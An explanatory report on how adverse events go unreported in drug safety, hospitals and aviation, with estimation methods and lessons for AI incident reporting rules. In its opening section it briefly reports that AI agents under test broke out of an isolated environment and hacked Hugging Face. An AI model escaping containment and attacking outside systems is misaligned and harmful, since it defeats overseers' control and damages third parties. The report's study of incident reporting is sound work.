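# Underreporting of adverse events and what it predicts for AI incident reporting

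## How reporting systems work and why events go unreported

Drug regulators, hospitals and aviation authorities run systems that collect reports of things going wrong. A doctor might report that a patient's liver failed after they took a new medicine, or a pilot might report that the crew misread a clearance. Many events are never reported, which researchers call underreporting. For decades they have measured it by comparing the reports with an independent count of what happened.

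California's SB 53 and similar state laws now require frontier developers, companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models above a computing-power limit set in law, to report "critical safety incidents". In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) pointed out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. A California emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a state report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI's disclosure, but only OpenAI's statement tied the attack to its models.

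Nobody outside the AI companies can say how many incidents those companies have kept to themselves, but outsiders can estimate how many harmful events hospitals fail to record. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) had physicians look for harm to a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. It then checked whether the hospitals' own systems held the same events, and found that they had not captured half of them.

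### Three established systems

The older systems deal mainly with adverse events, meaning harm to a person linked to a product, treatment or operation, whether or not anyone was at fault. Some also accept reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Most rely on spontaneous reporting, which means they wait for clinicians, patients or firms to send in reports and do not look for events themselves.

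National drug-reaction schemes combine voluntary and compulsory reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) traces the American rules to the deaths of more than 100 people who had taken Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it made companies report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors and patients may also report reactions to the FDA or the manufacturer, but they do not have to. Both kinds of report are meant to reveal harms that trials before approval were too small or too short to show.

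Around 2000, manufacturers submitted about 90 percent of the 235,000 reports the FDA received each year, according to *Error Reporting Systems*, a chapter of the National Academies' patient-safety report *To Err Is Human*. Manufacturers often learned of reactions from doctors, and if no doctor told the company about a reaction, the company's duty to report it was never triggered. Fear of the regulator cannot fully explain why doctors stayed silent, because the FDA does not regulate doctors and cannot punish them for what they report.

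Hospital incident systems operate within a single organisation. A nurse or doctor fills in a form, and the hospital's own safety staff read it to find the cause and prevent a repeat. Hospitals also find harm through medical record reviews and real-time patient monitoring. These had flagged 54 percent and 40 percent, respectively, of the 94 events that hospitals in the HHS inspector general's sample had captured, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Many US states and the agency that runs Medicare also require hospitals to report certain kinds of serious harm to them, so that regulators can hold the hospitals to account. In 2005 Congress tried to add a national scheme for sharing lessons between hospitals. The inspector general concluded in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025) that the scheme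 had fallen short of that purpose.

Aviation has separate systems for compulsory and confidential reports. When an accident kills or seriously injures someone, or substantially damages the aircraft, the operator must file a report within 10 days with the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent accident investigator (federal rule in eCFR, *Reports and statements to be filed*). Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can also write to the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds.

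*ASRS*, NASA's history of its Aviation Safety Reporting System (c. 2002), traces the system to a crash on 1 December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and discovered it only after landing. They told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. The FAA wanted such a channel but recognized that pilots would not trust one run by the agency that enforces the rules, so it asked NASA to act as an intermediary. ASRS opened in April 1976 and has since collected over 2 million reports.

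ASRS takes confidential reports: the receiver knows who sent the report but keeps the name from employers and enforcers. NASA's analysts can ring the pilot with questions, and they remove identifying details before the report enters the database. Anonymous reports, whose senders nobody knows, protect the sender more completely but rule out follow-up questions, and ASRS does not accept them. The FAA adds a limited immunity, or safe harbour, which protects people who report an event from some of the penalties for it. Accidents and crimes fall outside the scheme, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities. Because the data is stripped of names, airlines cannot pick out their own problems in it. In 1997 the FAA began a separate programme in which employees report directly to the airline and the FAA.

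### From event to report

For an event to become a useful report, someone has to notice it, recognise it as the kind of event the system is meant to collect, judge it worth reporting and send the report. Then somebody at the other end has to read it and act on it. Safety researchers have long analysed reporting as a series of steps like these. *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003) drew on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical plants to build a seven-stage version, which managers could use to find the weak stage in their own programme.

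Adverse events can be hard to notice. A drug reaction may appear long after the patient took the drug, or look like a common illness. The United crew learned only after landing that they had nearly flown into a mountain.

Other events are seen, but nobody recognises them as reportable. In *The Opportunity of Precursors*, James Bagian, who worked on patient safety at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), described a case from its hospitals in which a magnetic resonance scanner pinned a patient in place because the "sandbags" steadying him contained magnetic particles. The VA had never received a report like it. When its staff asked, they found that scanners often pulled pens and paper clips out of people's pockets, and hospital staff seem to have come to regard this as normal. Formal definitions can have the same effect. In the inspector general's study, hospital staff often explained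 that a missed event was not harm by their hospital's definition, or that they did not normally record such things. Where reporting is a legal duty, this step depends on the reporting threshold, the legal definition of which events must be reported. OpenAI's July incident was left out of California's system at this step.

Someone who recognises an event still has to decide whether reporting it is worth the trouble and the risk. The FAA lists several influences on that decision, including ignorance of the scheme, differences in motivation between parts of the aviation community, and how severe the event seems. The National Academies committee added doubts about confidentiality and the suspicion that nobody uses the reports.

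Sending a report is the easiest step for a researcher to check, but a count of unsent reports does not show why they were not sent. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of 94 events hospitals had captured, they were required to report 15 to an outside authority and reported 5. Some of the other 10 may have gone unreported because staff did not know the rule, and others because managers knew it and kept quiet, which would call for a different remedy.

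Losses at the last step, after a report has arrived, do not count as underreporting, but they reduce what anyone learns from the report. Fewer than 20 percent of the reports that pilots and others send to ASRS enter its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information, and even fewer led to any change. This neglect also leads to underreporting, because people who never see a result stop thinking a report is worth writing.

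The share of events that gets reported is the product of the shares that pass each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff notice 40 percent of events, recognise half of those as reportable, think half of those worth reporting, and send 90 percent of the reports they intend to send. The system then receives reports of 9 percent of events (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9). Even if a promise of immunity led staff to report every event they recognised as reportable, the figure would rise only to 20 percent, because immunity does not help staff notice events or recognise them as reportable.

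Training and clearer definitions help staff recognize reportable events. Payment, immunity and confidentiality affect whether staff decide to report them, and so does a mandate, a legal duty to report defined events, usually within a deadline and under penalty. A mandate can also change which events staff recognize, since its threshold defines what counts. Finding more events requires monitoring or searching records. A badly designed remedy can cause more events to be missed at an earlier stage. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what its risk assessments find, and has no duty to assess thoroughly, it has a reason to assess less.

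### Learning and accountability

A reporting system may be meant for learning, which means finding weaknesses and preventing a repeat, or for accountability, which means checking whether an organisation met its obligations and penalising it if it did not. The National Academies committee thought the two aims compatible in principle but difficult to satisfy together in practice. The difficulty is that learning from an event requires a candid account of what the sender did and why, including mistakes, and an enforcer or a plaintiff's lawyer would want the same account. A sender who could be punished for a report has a reason to leave out the important part or send nothing. But if reports go to someone who cannot punish, patients may never find out that a hospital keeps injuring people.

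The committee recommended two separate reporting systems. In one, organisations would have to report deaths and serious injuries, and the public would see the results. In the other, frontline staff would report near misses and minor harm voluntarily, under legal protection. The committee had little sympathy for hospitals that wanted serious cases kept confidential.

Bagian thought the designer of a reporting system had to choose its purpose, and that anyone who wanted to prevent harm should choose learning. He wrote that people who expect a regulation to produce reports are "living in a dream world", and quoted Charles Billings, a founder of ASRS: "in the final analysis all reporting is voluntary". Billings did allow that people report when others saw the event and they could be penalized for staying silent. If so, the force of a mandate depends on the chance that somebody else will find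 out.

Figures from the National Academies committee give some reason not to dismiss mandatory reporting outright. New York's mandatory hospital programme received about 20,000 reports a year, while a leading voluntary programme for medication errors had received about 3,000 in total since 1993. Colorado's mandatory programme received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. These figures don't settle whether mandates work better, because the programmes covered different events and nobody had counted how many events occurred. Mandatory reporting also doesn't have to serve accountability. The European Union makes many aviation reports compulsory, but its 2014 regulation sets prevention as their only objective and rules out blame and liability.

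Near misses are particularly useful for learning because they are far more common than accidents, and people talk about them more freely when nobody was hurt. A reporting system's design also strongly affects what people report. Near misses made up 0.05 percent of reports under the VA's old system and 95 percent under a new one that emphasised them.

The purpose of AI incident reporting is still undecided. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), existing frameworks collect different technical details partly because their designers disagree about what the reports are for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) divides reporting much as the National Academies did. It suggests that confidential reporting on the aviation model could ease companies' worries about their reputations, while accountability will probably require government involvement.

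### Counting what nobody reported

Researchers cannot tell from reports alone how many events went unreported. If reports double, harm may have doubled or people may have become more willing to report it, and Bagian and the FAA warn against inferring trends in events from trends in reports. To measure underreporting, researchers need a reference count, which is an independent count of events from case notes, sensors or logs. The underreporting rate is the share of events in the reference count that never reached the reporting system. If reviewers find 200 adverse events and staff reported 20 of them, the rate is 90 percent.

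In hospitals the usual method is case-note review, in which trained reviewers read a sample of patient records to find adverse events. A trigger tool speeds this up with a checklist of clues to look for, such as an order for an antidote. HHS OIG (2022) used physician reviewers to establish that one in four hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm during October 2018, and the 2025 study traced those same events. In aviation, recorders on the aircraft can serve a similar purpose. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded distance.

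Researchers can estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose doctors reported 60 cases of a reaction, hospital discharge records show 50, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The doctors reported 20 of the hospital's 50 cases, or 40 percent. If they reported 40 percent of all cases, their 60 reports imply a total of 150 (60 ÷ 0.4). The method assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. Severe cases tend to appear on both, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimates of total cases and underreporting too low.

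Reference counts are also incomplete, because a reviewer can find only what somebody wrote in the notes. The underreporting rate also depends on which harms the reviewer counts, and is higher when minor harm is included than when only deaths are. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent of the patient record is the company's own activity logs, and the company sets the conditions for outside access. When OpenAI let two research groups examine its agents' behaviour around the July incident, it limited them to 18 days, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May.

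## Counts of unreported drug reactions and hospital harm

The underreporting rate that researchers find depends a good deal on how they build the reference count. Some researchers phone patients who take a particular drug and ask what has happened to them. Others choose one diagnosis that is hard to mistake and collect every hospital case of it, or draw a random sample of admissions and have reviewers read each patient's notes. The better studies then check whether each patient's events appear in the reporting system. Weaker ones compare only rates, such as reactions per 10,000 doses, so any difference between the two groups of patients distorts the result.

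### Drug reactions

The figure that later papers usually quote comes from Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). They collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions, by any method, and calculated the share never reported to a local, regional or national scheme. The median was 94 percent, so in a typical study about one reaction in 17 was reported.

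The middle half of the studies found underreporting rates of 82 to 98 percent. To estimate the number of reactions from the number of reports, a regulator would have to multiply by about 5.6 at the low end (1 ÷ 0.18) and by 50 at the high end (1 ÷ 0.02). The median also combines different methods, drugs and countries, so it is not the underreporting rate of any particular scheme and is unsuitable for scaling up the report count for a particular drug.

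Doctors in general practice seem to report serious reactions more often than minor ones. Across five studies that allowed the comparison, the median underreporting rate was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for the more serious ones. Hospitals showed no such difference; across five hospital studies, the rate for serious reactions was 95 percent. In another 19 studies, each of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85 percent. Five studies are few to base a median on, but every group of studies suggests that doctors report less than half of serious reactions.

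A Canadian study gives stronger evidence because its count of cases is hard to dispute. It counted cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction, usually to a medicine, in which the outer layer of the skin dies and peels away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study found 674 cases nationally over six years, and that the national monitoring programme had received reports of 4 percent of them. Doctors could hardly have overlooked the condition and would normally have suspected a drug, so most of the underreporting must have happened later, when someone had to decide that a report was worth the trouble and then send it.

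Some newer figures are much better. Aung and colleagues cite an Australian hospital where staff had filed reports for 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Staff had also reported 47.5 percent of 80 cases of anaphylaxis (a sudden, dangerous allergic reaction) to drugs other than antimicrobials. Across several hospitals, staff had reported 43.7 percent of 222 anaphylaxis cases caused by antimicrobials. These figures do not show that reporting has improved everywhere since the Canadian study. The researchers checked for reports to each hospital's own system, which is easier than reporting to a national agency. Hospitals that study their own reporting are probably also better at it than most.

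*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) examined records from one municipality in Ghana for 2015 to 2019 and found about 1,200 suspected reactions, of which 36, or 3 percent, had reached the national centre. That share is as bleak as Hazell and Shakir's median, but the cause was different. Health workers had reported nearly all the others to the municipal health office, which never sent them on. These reports came from public health campaigns, such as deworming in schools and mass treatment with the antiparasitic drug ivermectin. If the office had forwarded them, the municipality would have exceeded the World Health Organization's target of 200 reports per million people in each of the five years. Training nurses to report would therefore have done little. The study counted only reactions that somebody had written down, so the true share reaching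 the centre was lower still.

Two brands of glaucoma eye drops are an extreme case of underreporting. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (2022), Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who worked for the manufacturer, recorded 94 reactions from phone calls to 246 patients over 60 days. The company had received 75 unprompted reports over five and a half years, during which it sold 195 million daily doses. Per dose, the rate of unprompted reports was 0.006 percent of the rate found through the calls.

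This comparison of rates is loose because the telephoned patients all lived in Peru, while the sales covered 13 countries, and nobody knows how many of the doses sold were used. More importantly, all 94 reactions were mild and 76 of them were eye irritation, so the underreporting rate of 99.99 percent mostly reflects people not reporting minor reactions to the drug company.

### Harm in hospitals

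Hospitals are a fairer test in one respect, since the person who sees the harm works in the same building as the office that collects the reports. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding adverse events among 795 patients in three large American hospitals in October 2004. The first was the hospitals' own voluntary reports. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, which are automated checks on the diagnosis codes recorded at discharge. In the third, nurses and pharmacists reviewed each record with a trigger tool, and physicians confirmed whether harm had occurred.

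Together the three methods detected 393 adverse events. Reviewers using the trigger tool found 354, the automated checks found 35, and staff reported 4. The "ten times" in the title therefore compares the trigger tool with the automated checks. Reviewers using the trigger tool found almost ninety times as many events as staff reported.

At one of the hospitals, a separate team reviewed the same patients' complete records to check the accuracy of each method. The trigger tool had identified 94.9 percent of the patients who had been harmed, while staff reports had identified none.

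Many of the injuries were minor, which explains more of the gap than neglect does. Of the 354 events, 204 were temporary injuries that needed some treatment but did not lengthen the stay. Neglect is a poor explanation because Classen and colleagues had chosen hospitals with well-established safety programmes and outside funding for safety research. Minor harm does not explain the whole gap, because the reviewers found four deaths and the staff reports included none.

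HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined 302 harm events that physicians had identified in a national sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The inspector general's office described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether staff had reported it internally. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40, or 14 percent. Of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, staff had reported 2. The unreported ones included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

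The office also asked administrators why reports were missing. They thought staff would not have seen 62 percent of all events as something to report, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not on this occasion. Even if staff had reported every event of the kinds they already recognised, hospitals would have captured only 38 percent of events. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events linked to catheters. All the administrators the office interviewed said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of their hospitals kept a list of what that included.

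The explanations are administrators' guesses about what colleagues had been thinking two years earlier. HHS OIG acknowledged that some hospitals might have lost reports or withheld them for fear of liability, so the 14 percent may be a little low. But the office accepted specialised systems such as infection logs as well as general incident forms, which may partly explain why its figure is so much higher than the 1 percent at Classen's three hospitals.

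### Did hospitals improve between 2012 and 2025?

HHS OIG repeated the study with events from October 2018 and found that hospitals had failed to capture 49 percent of them. In a memorandum to the Medicare agency, the office compared that figure with the earlier 86 percent and wrote that the change "suggests improvement". Some improvement is likely, but the two numbers measure different things.

The 2012 study covered incident reporting systems, which depend mainly on reports from staff. The 2025 study covered "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", and hospitals found most of the events they captured through record reviews or real-time monitoring of patients. A hospital could therefore capture a large share of events in 2025 even if its staff reported nothing, provided that it searched its own records, much as an AI developer might search its logs. If the office had counted only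 events that staff reported, the captured share would probably have been much smaller.

The two studies also treat uncertain answers differently. The 2012 study sorted every event into captured or not captured, while the 2025 study had a third group, 16 percent of events, for which the office could not tell. Only 94 of 266 events, or 35 percent, were definitely in a hospital's systems, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. If the unclear events count as missed, hospitals missed 65 percent of events in the 2025 study. Memory and record-keeping may account for some of the uncertainty, because the office surveyed hospitals in 2023, about five years after the events, compared with two years for the earlier study. Hospitals also answered for 89 percent of events in the later study, down from 97 percent.

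A fairer comparison, then, is a fall from 86 percent to between 49 and 65 percent, with much of the improvement probably due to better searching. The two studies cannot show whether nurses and doctors became more willing to report. In both studies, the severity of the harm made no clear difference to whether the hospital knew about it, which fits Hazell and Shakir's result for serious drug reactions in hospitals.

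### Estimating what both methods missed

All the hospital figures so far assume that the reviewers' list is complete. Capture-recapture does not require that assumption, and a study of one large English hospital provides the numbers to try it. For *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (2007), Sari, Sheldon and colleagues sampled 1,006 admissions from early 2004. Five nurses screened the notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors examined the records that showed any of them. The team then looked up the same patients in the hospital's incident system. They counted patient safety incidents, which include near misses as well as harm.

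| | Staff reported it | Staff did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found it in the notes | 33 | 270 |
| Reviewers did not find it | 21 | unknown |

The two methods found 324 incidents between them, 303 from the notes and 54 from reports. Staff had reported 33 of the 303 incidents that reviewers found, or 10.9 percent. If staff reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 496 (303 × 54 ÷ 33). Both methods would then have missed about 172 incidents, which is the unknown cell in the table.

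One fault in this estimate makes the total too low. Reviewers are most likely to find the same incidents that staff report, which inflates the overlap, the number the formula divides by. A nurse who fills in an incident form has probably also described the incident in the notes, and an event dramatic enough to prompt a form is easy to spot in a record. If reviewers had found every reported incident in the notes, their list would have grown to 324 and the overlap to 54, and the formula would give a total of 324 (324 × 54 ÷ 54), as if the reviewers had missed nothing.

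This happened in the hospital's own data. Falls made up 52 of the 324 incidents but 25 of the 33 that appeared on both lists, because a fall is hard to miss and staff know they should report it. Drug problems are easier to overlook, and only 2 of the 24 recorded were on both lists.

This changes the estimate for the kinds of incident that the hospital always expected staff to report, which cover all 54 reports. Reviewers found 118 of these incidents, and 33 were on both lists, so the formula gives a total of 193 (118 × 54 ÷ 33), of which staff reported 28 percent. For falls alone, reviewers found 48 and staff reported 29, with 25 on both lists, which implies a total of 56. For the other kinds of incident, reviewers found 70 and staff reported 25, with 8 on both lists, which implies a total of 219. Estimating the two groups separately therefore raises the total from 193 to 275 and lowers the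 reported share to 20 percent. The estimate for incidents other than falls rests on eight matches and could easily be some way off, but the total moves in the direction that the theory predicts.

The figure of 496 also contains an error in the opposite direction, which makes it too high. Over half of the 324 incidents were unplanned readmissions, infections and other events that staff did not necessarily have to report through this system, and nobody had reported them. Hospitals register every readmission, so reviewers can have missed only a few. But the formula assumes that they missed 39 percent of these events too, because they missed 21 of the 54 reported incidents. The two errors partly cancel, so 11 percent is a rough estimate of the share of all incidents that were reported. For incidents that staff knew they were supposed to report, the share was roughly 20 to 28 percent.

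Staff had reported an even smaller share of the incidents that injured a patient, 6 of the 136 that reviewers found. The 21 incidents that reviewers missed were all minor.

Staff at this hospital had reported only about half of the estimated 56 falls. A September 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes had failed to report 43 percent of falls that caused major injury and hospitalisation among residents on Medicare.

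### How far to trust the figures

Reference counts also contain errors. In the English hospital, two doctors independently judged each of 90 records. At least one doctor saw an incident in 32 of them, and the other disagreed in 9 of those. Cause is especially hard to judge when the patient was already ill. According to TechTarget, hospital staff in the 2025 inspector general's study said they could not distinguish about a fifth of the events they missed from the patient's underlying disease. Reviewers may have wrongly counted some of these as events, in which case there was nothing to report.

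Mistakes of that kind make underreporting look worse than it is, but they would have to be extremely common to account for it. If a third of the 253 unreported events in the 2012 study were not really harm, hospitals would have captured 40 of 209 events, or 19 percent, instead of 14 percent. Other errors make underreporting look smaller than it is, and Classen and colleagues thought that even their combined count was probably a minimum.

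A low reporting rate can still be good enough for some purposes. *Incident reporting and patient safety*, an editorial that accompanied the English study, argued that the value of such incomplete systems depends on what the reports are for. A drug regulator looking for an unknown danger needs only enough reports of something strange to prompt a closer look, and a handful can be enough when the reaction is rare and has few other causes.

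The eye-drop study suggests that the few reports people send are weighted towards the useful ones. Reactions missing from the product information made up 19 of the 75 unprompted reports about the glaucoma drops, but only 3 of the 94 reactions found by telephone. For artificial tears, the figures were 13 of 26 and 2 of 35. All the reactions found by telephone were mild, while 18 of the unprompted glaucoma reports described moderate or severe ones. Part of the difference arises because millions of users will produce rarer reactions than a few hundred will. Still, the company learned from the unprompted reports about problems that careful follow-up of a small group had not revealed.

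In such cases, underreporting delays investigation. Suppose a regulator starts to investigate a drug after three reports of toxic epidermal necrolysis. At the Canadian reporting rate of 4 percent, an average of 75 patients would have suffered it by the time the third report arrived (3 ÷ 0.04). At the Australian hospital's rate of 72 percent, the average would be about four.

Reports also need enough detail to be useful. Aung and colleagues cite a Brazilian study in which only 4.4 percent of 999 reports were complete enough to assess whether the drug caused the harm. A few reports also can't show that a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common. Doctors who see a heart attack in a 70-year-old patient have little reason to suspect the drug, and the extra cases look like those that would have happened anyway.

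Report counts are least useful as a measure of how safe a hospital is. In the 2012 study, 10 of the 34 administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed said their own data were sometimes hard to interpret. The office's two surveys found that harm affected 27 percent of hospitalised Medicare patients in October 2008 and 25 percent in October 2018. Over the same period, the share of harm events that hospitals had on record rose from 14 percent to at least 35 percent. Even allowing for the change in what the office counted, a hospital's internal total could have more than doubled while its patients were about as safe as before.

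Comparisons between hospitals have the same problem. In an invented example, one hospital harms 1,000 patients a year and its staff report 5 percent of cases, while another of equal size harms 500 and its staff report 20 percent. The first hospital files 50 reports and the second files 100, so the second looks twice as dangerous even though it harms half as many patients.

This matters in practice in England, where regulators have used reports to the national system to judge hospitals. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tested whether a hospital's annual reporting rate could be used to measure its safety, and found no significant association between reporting rates and mortality. Death rates are a crude measure of safety, as Classen and colleagues point out, so this does not prove that reporting and safety are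 unrelated. It does mean that regulators have no good grounds for treating a high count as either a bad or a good sign. The hospital that Sari and colleagues studied had a high rate of reporting to the national system, but its staff had reported only 6 of 136 harmful incidents.

A regulator that marks hospitals down for high counts also gives the more candid ones a reason to report less. Hospitals that rely on staff reports can misjudge which harms to work on. Falls made up 29 of the 54 staff reports in the English hospital, but only about a sixth of the incidents that the two methods found. Some of the American administrators worried that money would go to preventing falls, which happen suddenly and in plain sight, rather than blood clots, which develop over days and which staff seldom report.

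## Counts of unreported events in aviation

People who design reporting systems for AI often model them on aviation. Researchers can check how complete aviation reports are only where an independent record exists, such as an airline's own log or the output of radar software.

### What ASRS counts can show

ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system, received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 8,841 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing with the White House budget office, estimated about 126,000 reports for 2025, based on those received by 1 September.

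About 107,100 of those 126,000 reports, or 85 percent, come through airlines, which collect them from their own employees and forward them electronically. The total therefore depends on how many airlines forward reports as well as on how willing people are to write them. It also depends on traffic, and fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

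Counts of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't be converted into event rates, and NASA warns everyone who receives the data not to try. The warning at the front of *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of 50 reports about drones, gives the example of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. NASA receives several thousand reports of this a year, which could be over half of all such events or a small fraction. If it received 3,000, the true total could be under 6,000, or it could be 60,000 if crews reported one event in twenty. Near mid-air collisions might also seem to cluster in one area only because pilots there know more about ASRS.

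NASA treats the count as a minimum. If 881 reports of separate events describe aircraft off their assigned track, at least 881 such events happened. A captain, a first officer and a controller may all report the same event, so NASA's analysts combine their reports into one record.

ASRS's design also prevents outsiders from measuring how many events go unreported. The hospital researchers could match reports to patients, but nobody outside NASA can match ASRS reports to flights, because analysts remove names, companies and exact times and then destroy the original reports.

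### Wildlife strikes

The best counts of unreported events in aviation are of collisions with animals, nearly all of them birds. Airlines and airports keep their own records of these strikes, and reporting strikes to the FAA is voluntary. The FAA commissioned a wildlife consultant, Richard Dolbeer, to find out whether the share of strikes reported was rising and whether reporting should become mandatory. He used three kinds of reference count in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer 2009).

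| Period | Reference count | Share in the FAA's database |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2004, mostly the 1990s | Records of three airlines and three airports | About 20% |
| 1990–1994 | Engine maker's list of birds sucked into engines | 43% (128 of 299) |
| 2004–2008 | Engine maker's list of birds sucked into engines | 83% (247 of 297) |
| 2004–2008 | Extrapolation from 27 airports | 39% |

The engine maker's list gives the firmest evidence of improvement because Dolbeer made the same comparison in both periods. It covers only a serious kind of strike, though, so the 83 percent does not apply to strikes in general. The government biologists who maintain the database also add strikes they find in other sources, so some of the 247 may be in it even though nobody reported them to the FAA.

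The 39 percent estimate covers all strikes and rests on two assumptions. Dolbeer assumed that 27 airports with long-established wildlife control programmes reported every strike, and that the true strike rate was the same at all other airports. The 27 airports reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 aircraft movements (take-offs and landings). The other 214 passenger airports in the same states reported 6.50, and 281 in the remaining states reported 7.11. Weighted by traffic, the average reported rate was 11.29, which is 39 percent of 29.23.

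The second assumption is doubtful, because an airport with a bird problem has more reason to set up a wildlife programme. The 27 airports also reported 3.6 times as many damaging strikes per movement as the others in their states. If every airport reported all its damaging strikes, the true strike rate at the 27 was 3.6 times as high. The true rate elsewhere would be about 8 instead of 29, and airports would have reported roughly 90 percent of all strikes.

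That figure is surely too high, because airlines do not seem to report all their damaging strikes. Among the 13 largest carriers, the reported rate of damaging strikes varied more than ninefold, which is hard to explain by routes and aircraft types alone. Another rough check gives a figure in between. The reported strike rate at passenger airports was about 3.2 times as high in 2004–2008 as in 1990–1994. If airports had reported 20 percent of strikes in the earlier period and the true rate had stayed the same, they would have reported 64 percent in the later one. But the populations of several large bird species grew between the two periods, so some of the increase was probably real.

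Dolbeer later revised the estimate for 2004–2008 to 42 percent and put the share for 2009–2013 at 47 percent, according to Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015). The three-point revision is more than half the five-point gain between the two periods. The share almost certainly rose between the 1990s and 2013, but its exact level is uncertain.

Crews and airports seem to report damaging strikes more reliably than harmless ones. Between 1990 and 2008, the number of strikes reported each year rose from 1,759 to 7,516. The number that damaged the aircraft rose from 340 in 1990 to 762 in 2000, then fell to 512 in 2008. Damaging strikes made up 15 to 19 percent of reports for most of the 1990s and 7 percent in 2008, so most of the additional reports described harmless collisions. Passenger airports reported 23 times as many strikes per takeoff or landing as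 smaller airfields used by private aircraft, but only 5 times as many damaging ones. In the hospital studies, by contrast, severity made no clear difference to reporting. Repairing a damaged aircraft creates paperwork, whereas an injury to a patient can be mistaken for part of the illness.

The total number of reported wildlife strikes was a misleading measure of danger. By 2013 reported strikes had risen to 11,399, 6.2 times the 1990 figure, while damaging strikes were 605, 21 percent below their 2000 peak, according to the trade publication AIN (2015). Dolbeer thought that better wildlife control explained part of the decline in damaging strikes. Reported strikes with Canada geese had fallen since 2000 even though the goose population had grown. Total reported strikes have kept rising since 2013, and Flight Safety Foundation's *Wildlife Strikes on the Rise* gives a total of 22,372 for 2024,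 14 percent more than in 2023.

Dolbeer advised against compulsory reporting in 2009 and again in 2015, arguing that the FAA already had enough reports to follow national trends and identify the most hazardous species. The argument works well for species but is weaker for trends in all strikes, because the share reported was changing and Dolbeer relied partly on the steadier figures for damaging strikes. He also noted a serious gap in the data because some airports and airlines hardly took part. Between 2004 and 2008, 84 of 522 passenger airports had no reported strikes. An airport with no reports cannot use the database to work out which birds to keep off its runways.

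Reporting rose without a mandate, but the government did much to encourage it. The FAA promoted reporting across the industry. From 2004 it also required passenger airports to give staff who deal with wildlife eight hours of training a year, including how to report strikes and why it matters. Government biologists helped 42 airports in 1991 and 764 in 2008. Airport operators also grew more worried about being sued after a strike. These changes overlapped, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

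### Losses of separation

Radar software can record some events whether or not anyone reports them. One is a loss of separation, in which two aircraft fly closer together than safety standards permit. The FAA classed a loss of separation caused by an air traffic controller as an operational error. It has used software for many years to detect these errors at the centres that handle aircraft between airports, according to AIN's *DOT Report* (2013). The FAA did not bring similar software, the Traffic Analysis and Review Program, to the facilities that handle traffic around airports until about 2010.

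Underreporting at the Dallas–Fort Worth approach facility had shown why the software was needed. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2008) found seven managers responsible for misclassifying operational errors and so underreporting them. It urged the FAA to install the software there quickly and to take quality checks away from the managers of every facility, because they had a conflict of interest. In a follow-up audit, the office concluded that the problem was not systemwide, but that the FAA's controls on reporting were weak.

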